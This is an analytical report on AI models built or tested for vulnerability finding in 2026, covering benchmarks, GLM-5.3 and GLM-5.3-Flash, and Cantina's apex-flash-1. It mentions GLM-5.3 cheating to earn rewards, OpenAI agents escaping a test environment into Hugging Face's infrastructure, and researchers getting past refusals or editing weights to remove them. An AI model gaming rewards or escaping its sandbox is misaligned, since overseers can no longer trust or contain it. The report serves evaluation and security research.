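Semgrep's later results for IDORs were similar. Its *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had taken the lead, while Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as Opus 4.8 for roughly a seventh of the cost. Semgrep was still investigating how much GLM-5.3's results varied between runs. In the summer of 2026, a buyer could get Opus 4.8-level detection cheaply, but with less consistency. That was attractive for routine scanning, though a poor substitute for Mythos on the hardest exploits.

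### Models trained for security

General open models had obvious room for improvement at specific security tasks, and several companies trained models for those tasks before Cantina did. The companies differed in what they trained their models to do and in how much of each model they made available.

Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is available only as part of MDASH, the company's system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) calls the model "compact" but gives no parameter count. Microsoft designed it to handle up to 90% of the work and leave the hardest 10% to a larger model, in this case GPT-5.4. Microsoft claims a 50% saving over the best combination of OpenAI models it had previously used in MDASH.

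The pair's score of almost 96% on CyberGym comes from the most generous of three scoring methods, which accepts any input that crashes the program, even through a flaw other than the one described. The score falls to 90.4% when at least one submitted input must trigger the known flaw, and to 86.3% when the system must choose a single input to submit. Suleyman and Gallot compare their 96% with scores between 83.2% and 85.6% for four competitors, but don't specify which method produced those scores. If it was the strictest, Microsoft's lead over the best competitor shrinks from about ten percentage points to less than one.

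Cisco's Antares models are much smaller, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on a single graphics processor. According to the model card from fdtn-ai, Cisco's Foundation AI group, the 350-million version has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users must fill in a form and wait for a manual review before they can download it.

The test for Antares has 500 tasks from 290 real code repositories. The model is told only the general category of a vulnerability, such as "OS command injection", and has 15 commands to search the code before it submits a list of files. Antares-3B scored an F1 of 0.223, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.221, or 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting. GLM-5.2, which has about 250 times as many parameters as Antares-3B, scored 0.186.

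This is the best evidence from before October that specialised training can make up for a model's small size. Cisco started with IBM's 350-million-parameter model, which scored 0.001. Training on worked examples raised the score to 0.108, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.135, so most of the improvement came from the examples. But Cisco trained Antares for exactly this kind of task, while the other models had no specific training for it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, so the test may partly measure how well a model works within the 15-command limit. All the scores are also low. Even Antares-3B named, on average, only 22% of the files it should have found.

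Antares-350M is also a poor fit for the expense app. It does best with flaws that leave a recognisable pattern in the text of the code, and fdtn-ai lists incorrect permissions among the flaws the model handles badly.

The third specialised model, dfs-large1, comes from the security company depthfirst, which tested it on its own benchmark. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) plots the model's recall against its cost but gives neither the model's size nor the terms of outside access. The company had announced dfs-large1 earlier with results on part of the benchmark. Those results differ from the August ones because depthfirst has since added more programming ecosystems and types of flaw to the benchmark.

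The benchmark is harder than CyberGym. It contains 910 known vulnerabilities in 253 snapshots of real software, and the model gets no description of any of them. Finding some of them requires following a request through several repositories. The main score is recall, so false alarms don't lower it. depthfirst measured precision separately, on 27 of the snapshots, and found that the models with the best recall tended to have the worst precision. Stronger models kept looking and reported more, including many flaws that would need unrealistic conditions or do no real harm. depthfirst keeps the scored examples private, which protects them from ending up in training data but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

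Microsoft's 96% and Cisco's 0.223 are not comparable because they measure different things. CyberGym, for example, would not include the expense app's flaw, because it doesn't cause a crash. Cisco's test would give a model full marks for naming the file that serves receipts, even if the model could not identify what was wrong with it. depthfirst would require the model to report the missing check, but not to log in as Ben and fetch Ana's receipt.

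Even the same general models change places from one test to another:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: finding IDORs, F1 | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Pedhapati and colleagues: rediscovering Fider flaws, weighted by severity | 89% | 60% | 69% |
| fdtn-ai: naming vulnerable files, F1 | 0.221 | 0.186 | – |

GPT-5.5 scored about half as high as GLM-5.2 in the first test and 50% higher in the second. The harness is part of the reason, since Hacktron's test used one built for security work. Changing the test and harness can reverse the ranking of two models, so two models cannot be ranked by scores from different tests.

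On 21 September, 13 days before Cantina released apex-flash-1, the Belgian security company Aikido published its closest forerunner, Altar, another open-weights model for security work. Marchandon reports in *Belgium's Aikido launches cybersecurity AI model as demand for local tools grows* that Aikido made Altar by compressing and customising GLM-5.3, and that the Belgian bank Belfius would be among the customers using it. The launch coverage gave no scores for Altar.

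## August 2026: GLM-5.3-Flash, the model Cantina built on

GLM-5.3, the basis of Altar, was the larger of two models that Z.ai released in August. Cantina built apex-flash-1 on the smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash. In Cantina's test, Flash solved 36 of the 60 tasks before any further training and apex-flash-1 solved 40, so Flash could already do most of what apex-flash-1 can do. But Z.ai published much more about GLM-5.3's security skills than about Flash's, and the two models differ in more than size.

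### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes it as a bet that more post-training could improve coding and security skills without a larger model. Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after it has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same starting point as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The two models have the same number of parameters, which fits the claim but does not prove it.

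In post-training, the model attempted tasks in simulated workspaces. Z.ai needed more of these than its developers could build, so it had agents build some, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A separate grader agent scored the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one. The company also tried to stop the model from earning rewards by cheating, but with limited success. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model cheated in later tests run by the security company Irregular.

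Z.ai calls the model's security skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected, but the skill came partly from deliberate training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at exploiting them, which was unexpected.

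### What the security scores measure

Z.ai's model card gives results for three security tests:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours (of 869 tasks) | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (of 869 tasks) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

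Z.ai labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the same scores to Mythos 5. Since Fable's classifiers are meant to block attack work, the high exploit scores seem more likely to come from Mythos.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks drawn from 188 projects written in C or C++. In each task, an agent must trigger a known flaw, and an attempt succeeds only if an error-detecting tool registers the flaw. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by the Italian technology company noze, reports that the same agent and model solved 3.45% of the tasks when given the least information in advance and 17.12% when given the most. Z.ai's card does not specify which level of information Z.ai used.

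GLM-5.3 has the highest CyberGym score in Z.ai's table, but this means little. Z.ai ran the test once, and the standard error of a score of 84.5% on 1,507 tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.845 \times 0.155}{1507}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. GLM-5.3's lead over the Anthropic model is 0.7 points, about 11 tasks. Microsoft's MDASH scored 86.3% even by its strictest method.

Triggering a known flaw is also much easier than discovering a new one. In CyberGym's search for unknown flaws, agents produced 759 crashes in software already patched for the known flaws. People sorted through these crashes and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities.

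ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into an exploit. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and appears to be the test Brumley described. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is therefore an average of partial progress and does not mean it fully exploited half the flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% without fully exploiting any.

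Models sometimes make this progress through a flaw other than the one the task is about, as in Enclave's test. According to noze, 36.4% to 83.1% of the capabilities came from the intended flaw, depending on the model.

ExploitGym covers ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Z.ai restricted the agents' network access to prevent cheating. The precaution was reasonable because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their own ExploitGym environment weeks earlier and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

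The test's "two hours" are not hours on a clock. Z.ai rescaled the time using a standard speed for each model, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In another post, noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company interprets this as giving the models equal numbers of tokens. A more natural reading is that Z.ai divided the tokens a model used by its standard speed, which would give the faster model more tokens. Ignoring time spent running tools, two hours would then allow

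$$115 \times 7200 = 828{,}000 \text{ tokens for GLM-5.3}$$

$$40 \times 7200 = 288{,}000 \text{ tokens for Kimi K3}$$

On this reading, Kimi's six-hour result, with 864,000 tokens, is the fairer comparison with GLM-5.3's two-hour result. GLM-5.3 still leads by 105 tasks to 70, but this is much closer than 105 to 36.

These tests are a poor guide to whether a model would find the missing check in the expense app, where the hard part is noticing the flaw. Semgrep's test of IDORs, on which GLM-5.3 did about as well as Opus 4.8, is more relevant to Cantina's work.

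### The delay, the safeguards and the licence

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. Customers could still use the model through Z.ai's API, subscription and coding tool, as SemiAnalysis (2026) notes, so the delay only stopped people from altering the model or running it unobserved. Axios also mentions a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

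Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said it had designed these safeguards to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs and authorised testing. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Even after two weeks of testing, anyone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can train the model further to weaken its refusals. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would help agents develop exploits even with its safeguards in place.

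A delay can still give defenders time to repair flaws. By 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings in open-source projects, 1,097 of them of high or critical severity. Only 53 were public, and the finders were still withholding details of the rest under embargo. According to noze, several organisations contributed to the register, and the security company Clouditera alone submitted 56% of the findings, so the total doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 can find.

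Sources disagree about when the weights came out. Z.ai had promised them for around 28 August, and noze gives the date as 25 August. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written in the week Z.ai released Flash, says the weights are due and their licence is unannounced. Z.ai may have created the download page on 25 August and added the weights later. They were public by 2 September, when noze counted 94,403 downloads.

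GLM-5.3's licence is almost the same as the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software, but Z.ai added one condition. A company that offers the model as a service, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Flash's licence doesn't have this condition, which wouldn't affect a company of Cantina's size anyway.

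### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai announced Flash on 26 August and released its weights under the plain MIT licence. Some listings give the 25th, which may again be the date of the download page. Many programmers had already used the model without knowing who made it, because Z.ai had offered it anonymously as "ox-alpha" on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that give access to many models. Z.ai says it became the most popular model of the week. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, almost five times as often as GLM-5.3.

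Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion active. Flash accepts up to a million tokens of context and can write up to 128,000 tokens at a time. Unlike GLM-5.3, it also accepts images and video, which could help with black-box testing, where a model may need to see a page as a user does.

Despite its name, Flash has a different architecture from the larger GLM-5.3, and Z.ai trained it on a newer collection of 30 trillion tokens that included images. Its results in ordinary programming and office work are still close to GLM-5.3's. On the programming test DeepSWE, Flash scored 63.4, compared with 66.9 for GLM-5.3 and 46.2 for GLM-5.2. On AutomationBench, Flash scored 48.8 and GLM-5.3 scored 48.2.

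Z.ai's documentation for Flash doesn't discuss any security tests. GLM-5.3's scores can't be used instead, because Flash may not have had the same security training that produced them. Z.ai also doesn't mention a security review of Flash, although it released Flash's weights during or just after its review of GLM-5.3.

### Why Flash is cheap

Flash has fewer than half as many active parameters as GLM-5.3, so each token takes much less computation. It also uses fewer resources for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the model compares every new token with all the previous ones, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. The model also keeps data about each earlier token in memory, in a "KV cache". Both of these demands matter for agents, whose input keeps growing as they work.

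Flash combines two kinds of attention that use less compute than standard attention. Linear attention compresses earlier text into a running summary, which works well for nearby context. Sparse attention uses an index to pick out a limited number of relevant tokens from anywhere in the text. Flash merges every four entries in this index into one. In the expense app, sparse attention might help the model retrieve a permission rule from 300,000 tokens earlier without comparing every token in between.

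Z.ai calculates that Flash needs about a third of GLM-5.3's attention computation and that its KV cache is 4.44 times smaller per layer. Flash also has fewer layers, 45 compared with 78 if GLM-5.3 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2. For the whole model, the cache is then smaller by a factor of

$$4.44 \times \frac{78}{45} \approx 7.7$$

A provider can therefore fit more long conversations into the same memory. Z.ai serves Flash on Chinese AI chips, which have relatively little memory, and says its software brought the cost per token close to that of mainstream NVIDIA processors.

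The hosting company Featherless lists GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (*zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*, 2026). APXML's *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists the same prices. Neither Featherless nor APXML says whether these prices are regular or promotional, but Z.ai describes its own cost figures for Flash as discounted, so the regular price may be higher. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million tokens for input and $4.40 for output.

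Agents also benefit from a lower price for cached input, $0.03 per million tokens for Flash and $0.26 for GLM-5.3. The harness sends the whole conversation again in each round, and the provider can reuse most of its earlier computation. Suppose that an investigation of the expense app uses 0.5 million new input tokens, 4.5 million cached ones and 0.05 million output tokens. Flash would cost

$$0.5 \times 0.15 + 4.5 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.50 \approx \$0.24$$

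and GLM-5.3 would cost $2.09 for the same tokens.

The difference is even larger on the Intelligence Index, a set of general tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Flash scored 57 at a discounted cost of $0.045 per task, while Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 per task, about 52 times the cost. Much of apex-flash-1's price advantage over Opus 5 in Cantina's test therefore probably comes from Flash.

Providers can charge these prices because they share their hardware among many customers. APXML estimates that running Flash at 16-bit precision takes at least eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which would be expensive for an occasional scan.

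### Anthropic's tests

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Most of the paper's tests were on GLM-5.3, but some were on Flash.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. These figures count successful attempts, not the number of flaws exploited. If each of the 41 flaws got ten attempts, Mythos's 56 successes could have come from anywhere between six and 41 flaws, so they do not contradict Brumley's result of 30.

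Anthropic also ran an internal test in which models had to take full control of a program's execution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's script engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

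In one test, Flash received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw, and combined the two into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40, which Tom's Hardware estimates would buy 100 to 300 million tokens. The test shows that Flash could do difficult exploit work before Cantina trained it, but one success is little evidence of how often it would succeed. It also doesn't show that Flash could have discovered the flaws.

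Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After Anthropic altered the models' weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are risky. But CAISI, which does not sell models, had already judged on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weights model for cyber work.

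## 4 October 2026: what Cantina published and how the model was trained

Cantina published apex-flash-1 on 4 October, 39 days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash. Unless Cantina had the GLM-5.3-Flash weights early, it trained and tested its model in less than six weeks.

Most details of the release come from Le Fil IA, a French news site that summarised an article in the AI publication MarkTechPost. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, a second model checks the sources, and no person reads the text before it goes online. The summary could easily contain a mistake, although its numbers are at least consistent. For example, the reported 321.3 billion parameters fit the 320 billion that Z.ai gives for Flash, and the percentages for each type of flaw work out to whole numbers of cases.

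### The contents of the release

The weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, like those of Flash. A rival security company could therefore sell a product that includes apex-flash-1, and the licence does not limit the model to authorised testing. There is also an experimental variant with altered refusals.

The parameter count comes from the metadata of the weight files. It suggests that the download is the whole model, so users don't need to combine it with a separate copy of Flash.

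Le Fil IA names Yeta Labs as Cantina's partner in the release, but doesn't explain what Yeta Labs is or what it contributed.

Users can run the model with vLLM, SGLang or Transformers, three common programs for running language models. Le Fil IA mentions no hosted version. Trying apex-flash-1 therefore requires suitable hardware or a provider willing to host it, which the licence allows, whereas Flash can be tried on Featherless for a few cents.

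Outsiders can't repeat the training with the weights alone. They would also need the tasks, the verifiers and the training code, and Le Fil IA doesn't report that Cantina released any of these.

### A worker for a larger model

Cantina presents apex-flash-1 as a worker directed by a larger model. According to Le Fil IA, apex-flash-1 should be able to read code, use tools, develop exploits and verify results. The larger model decides what to investigate.

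In the expense app, the larger model might find from the code that receipts, exports and approvals all depend on who is logged in. It would then give three copies of apex-flash-1 separate assignments. One copy would log in as Ben, request Ana's receipt and report the response. Most of the tokens in this work go into reading files and repeating requests, so it makes sense to use a cheap model for it.

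Microsoft's MDASH divides the work differently, with the small model doing most tasks on its own. The possible saving from such a split depends mainly on how much work the large model keeps. Suppose a team moves 90% of its tasks from a large model to a worker that costs one thirty-first as much per task, roughly the ratio between Opus 5 and apex-flash-1 in Cantina's test. The new cost, as a share of the old one, would be

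$$\frac{0.9}{31} + 0.1 \approx 0.13$$

More than three quarters of the remaining bill would come from the large model, so an even cheaper worker would save little more. The real saving would probably be smaller, because hard tasks tend to use more tokens and the large model may also have to direct the worker. Microsoft claims a saving of only 50%, although SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft compared against a mix of OpenAI models that already included the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

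Microsoft also supplies the rest of the system, whereas users of apex-flash-1 have to choose the larger model and connect the two themselves.

That choice affects whether sensitive code stays in-house, which is one of the main reasons to use open weights. If the model directing apex-flash-1 is Opus 5, Anthropic still receives whatever Opus needs to plan the work, probably including descriptions of the flaws and some of the code. Anthropic's safeguards could also block the assignments. Avoiding both problems requires a second open model. GLM-5.3, an obvious candidate, has more than twice as many parameters as apex-flash-1.

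### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Cantina trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, an established method by 2026. Developers had used it extensively to train reasoning models, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as part of a massive step in performance that began in late 2024.

The particular algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* links it to the DeepSeekMath paper, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. It makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. In the standard version, the strength of the push for attempt $i$ depends on

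$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Suppose the model tries the expense app eight times, and the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so a rare success is weighted heavily. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

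The base model matters so much because GRPO can only reinforce something the model already does at least occasionally. This makes it better at making an unreliable skill reliable than at creating a new one. Flash could already solve more than half of Cantina's test tasks, so there was plenty to reinforce.

The attempts ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Le Fil IA. Codex is therefore the natural harness for apex-flash-1, which was trained with its tools and its way of returning results. Another harness might still work better, since GPT-5.5 did much worse in Codex than in a harness built for security work in Hacktron's test on Fider. But apex-flash-1 may lose some of its training advantage when the tools change, and Le Fil IA gives no results from other harnesses.

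### What LoRA changed

Adjusting all 321 billion parameters would require far more memory than running the model, because the training software has to store extra numbers for each parameter it changes. Cantina mostly avoided this by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is a correction to it:

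$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. Cantina used a rank of 256. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size chosen only for illustration, the share of numbers to train would be

$$\frac{2 \times 4096 \times 256}{4096^2} = 12.5\%$$

Many LoRA projects use ranks of 64 or less, so Cantina allowed for fairly large changes. It also trained some parameters in full, without LoRA, but Le Fil IA doesn't specify which. After training, a developer can add the correction to the original matrix without changing the model's size or speed, so apex-flash-1 should need about as much computation per token as Flash.

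Le Fil IA's account also doesn't name the 50 vulnerabilities or the software they came from, or explain how the verifiers awarded points. It omits the number of attempts per task, the training time and the cost, and mentions no effort to preserve Flash's refusals or safety review before the release. Cantina may have published some of this itself. But outsiders would need the verifiers to tell whether the model sometimes earned its reward without using the intended flaw, as an open model did in Enclave's test.

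### Fifty real flaws

Cantina trained the model on 150 tasks drawn from only 50 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appeared in three versions, which Le Fil IA calls guided white-box, targeted white-box and targeted black-box. The two white-box versions, which made up two thirds of the tasks, gave the model the source code. Le Fil IA doesn't define "guided" or "targeted", but both words suggest that the model was given some direction about where to look or what to achieve. If so, the training suits carrying out specific assignments better than searching a whole company's software without direction.

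The percentages that Le Fil IA reports correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Type of flaw | Share | Cases | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, identity and scope | 72% | 36 | 108 |
| Accounting and numerical precision | 18% | 9 | 27 |
| Time checks, business rules and SSRF | 10% | 5 | 15 |

The first group includes the missing check in the expense app. Authorisation is what a user may do, identity is who the user is, and scope is how far a permission extends. For example, an employee's permission to see receipts might cover only their own, their department's or the whole company's.

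The three critical flaws that Pedhapati and colleagues list among the 15 in Fider all belong to this group. One let an attacker supply their own verification key and take over an account without logging in. Another allowed unlimited guesses at a sign-in code. The third let an invitation or verification key from one organisation work in another.

The group also matches what Apex mostly finds. If apex-flash-1 is better than Flash at anything, it should be this kind of work.

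Accounting flaws look different. Suppose the expense app converts each line of a claim into euros and rounds it up to the next cent. An employee who splits a €1 claim into 1,000 lines, each worth a tenth of a cent, would receive €10. Someone in the accounts department would probably notice the 1,000 lines, but a smart contract has no such reviewer, so an attacker's program can repeat a profitable rounding error until the money is gone.

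Nine of the 50 cases involved this sort of error, which probably reflects Cantina's background in blockchain code. Le Fil IA also says the training used "protocol" environments close to those in real use. In Cantina's business, a protocol is often a financial application on a blockchain, like Uniswap, but Le Fil IA doesn't confirm that it uses the word this way.

The last five cases cover three types of flaw, so the model can have seen at most three of any one type. A failed time check might let someone use an expired link, and a broken business rule might let people approve their own claims. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means getting a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly, for instance to a machine inside the company's network. One of the high-severity flaws in Fider was an SSRF. The model had so little practice with these types of flaw that any improvement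 on them would have to come mostly from general skills, such as testing a guess properly.

None of the listed categories covers memory errors, the usual route to taking over a browser or an operating system. Pedhapati and colleagues note that browsers and operating-system kernels require different skills from ordinary web applications. Cantina's training therefore gives no reason to expect apex-flash-1 to beat Flash on CyberGym or ExploitBench. The "exploit development" it practised probably involved sending the right sequence of requests more than taking control of a processor.

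Fifty cases is also a small number for teaching a model the general idea that models lacked in Semgrep's test. The 36 permission flaws would help much less if most were variations on the textbook example.

### Who can run it

At the 16-bit precision of the published weights, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone need

$$321.3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 643 \text{ GB}$$

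The KV cache comes on top of that. It is small for a single conversation, but a server usually runs many agents at once.

A standard server with eight NVIDIA H100 processors has slightly too little memory. Each H100 has 80 GB, for a total of 640 GB, of which APXML's *Step 3.5 Flash* counts only 576 GB as usable. Eight of the newer H200s have 1,128 GB, which is more than enough.

A company can rent such a server instead of buying one. At an assumed $3 per processor per hour, eight H200s cost $24 an hour. The earlier example investigation cost $0.24 with hosted Flash, so the server would have to complete 100 such investigations an hour to match that price. A business that uses as many tokens as Cantina says it does could keep the server busy, but a company that tests its expense app after each update could not and would be paying mostly for privacy and control.

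Help Net Security's *Cisco's open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026) reports that Cisco designed the Antares models for universities, public institutions and small security teams, which can run them on their own hardware. The 1-billion-parameter version needs about 2 GB for its weights at 16-bit precision. The models only locate suspect files, so they can't replace a model that tests suspected vulnerabilities.

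### Compressed copies

Most people who run apex-flash-1 themselves will probably use a compressed copy. Le Fil IA reports that volunteers have already made 4-bit versions. This kind of compression, called quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely, a bit like rounding prices to the nearest euro. It reduces the memory for the weights roughly as follows:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Hardware with enough memory |
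|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, as published | 2 | 643 GB | Eight H200s |
| 8-bit | 1 | 321 GB | Four H200s |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 161 GB | Two H200s |

Actual files are often somewhat larger because their makers keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The last row is still realistic, since *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8* describes a compressed model with 284 billion parameters, most of them in 4-bit form, that runs on two H200s.

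The 8-bit row is relevant because Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3-Flash* labels the base model as FP8, an 8-bit format. If the main weights are in that format, apex-flash-1 as published takes about twice as much memory as the base model, with the same number of parameters.

A desktop Mac with 256 GB of memory could also hold a 4-bit copy of apex-flash-1, provided that Mac software supports the model's architecture. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts the price of four 256 GB machines at roughly $38,000, or $9,500 each. Raschka jokes in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that Flash might justify buying an expensive Mac Studio with 256 or 512 GB.

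A single gaming graphics card can be enough to run a large model if the computer has a lot of ordinary memory, because the experts that the model doesn't use for a given token can stay in that slower memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion parameters this way.

The price is speed. A 4-bit copy of apex-flash-1 has to read about 9 GB of active parameters for every token it writes. If they all came from ordinary memory that delivers 200 GB per second, the limit would be

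$$\frac{200}{18 \times 0.5} \approx 22 \text{ tokens per second}$$

At that rate, writing the 50,000 output tokens in the example investigation would take at least 38 minutes, plus the time to process the input. That might be acceptable for a scan that runs overnight.

It is less clear what compression does to the model's skill. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that an extreme 1-bit copy of that model picks the same most likely next token as the original 88.2% of the time. If disagreements occurred independently, the chance of getting through 20 tokens without one would be

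$$0.882^{20} \approx 0.08$$

Many disagreements are harmless, such as a different word for the same thing. But an agent also writes commands, file names and account numbers, where one wrong token can ruin a test.

A 4-bit copy of apex-flash-1 discards about three quarters of the published data, far more than Unsloth removed to make the 4-bit copy of DeepSeek's model that it calls "near lossless". DeepSeek had already published much of its model in a 4-bit format, so Unsloth's 4-bit copy, at 500.7 GB, is less than 2% smaller than its 508.4 GB lossless copy. LoRA training also tends to change parameters only slightly, and rounding could erase some of these changes. Le Fil IA gives no scores for the compressed copies of apex-flash-1, so Cantina's results apply only to the version it tested.

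Pruning, which removes whole experts, is another way to shrink a model. Aikido made Altar by pruning GLM-5.3, according to Le Fil IA. OpenMOSE's *GLM-5.3-Flash-REAP-250B-A18B* describes a pruned version of Flash with 250 billion parameters, about 22% fewer than the original. OpenMOSE warns that Flash has "no spare experts" and that its experts are specialists, so the choice of which to remove matters a great deal. A pruned model could still write good code but lack an expert it needed to find an unusual permission flaw.

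## Cantina's test: 40 of 60 tasks at an estimated $2.38

Cantina tested three models: apex-flash-1, the GLM-5.3-Flash model it started from, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The results are good evidence that apex-flash-1 is cheap to run, but much weaker evidence of how skilled it is compared with the other two.

### The 60 tasks

The test consists of 20 real vulnerabilities, each in the same three versions as the training cases. Each model attempted every task once in an isolated environment, and a verifier then inspected the target's final state.

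The 20 cases are almost certainly additional to the 50 that Cantina used in training. Le Fil IA doesn't say so, but it reports 150 training tasks, which is three versions of all 50 cases. If Cantina had set aside 20 of the 50, only 30 cases, or 90 tasks, would have been left for training. With the additional 20, the whole collection would contain 70 cases and 210 tasks.

Keeping a case out of the training data stops the model from memorising its solution, but the case may still closely resemble one the model trained on. Suppose the expense app had one flaw in its receipts page and another in its export page, and Cantina trained on the first and tested on the second. Training would already have exposed the model to how the app identifies its users and where its developers tend to forget a check. Le Fil IA doesn't report whether any software appears in both sets. It also gives the mix of flaw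 types only for the training cases, so the share of permission flaws in the test may be higher or lower than the 72% in training.

The table adds a 95% Wilson interval to each score. This is a standard estimate of the range of true success rates that fit the score, and it assumes that the 60 tasks are independent.

| Model | Tasks solved | pass@1 | 95% interval | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
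| apex-flash-1 | 40 | 66.7% | 54–77% | $2.38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 36 | 60.0% | 47–71% | $4.56 |
| Claude Opus 5, "High" setting | 43 | 71.7% | 59–81% | $74.68 |

Le Fil IA doesn't break these scores down by version, which makes them hard to interpret. Of the 60 tasks, 40 came with source code and 20 were black-box. A model could match apex-flash-1's score by solving every task that came with source code and none of the black-box ones, but it would be no use for testing a live application from outside. A model that solved about two thirds of each version would get the same score and be quite good at such testing.

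The verifiers also check only whether the model achieved the goal, so a model that pursued ten imaginary flaws before proving the real one would still pass, although a customer would probably have received eleven reports. One way to test for false successes is to include targets with no flaw. Enclave's test included four repaired targets alongside the 11 vulnerable ones, and Tsarimi reports that DeepSeek's model broke into none of the four. Le Fil IA mentions no repaired targets in Cantina's test.

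There are no results at all for the variant of apex-flash-1 with altered refusals, which Cantina didn't evaluate separately.

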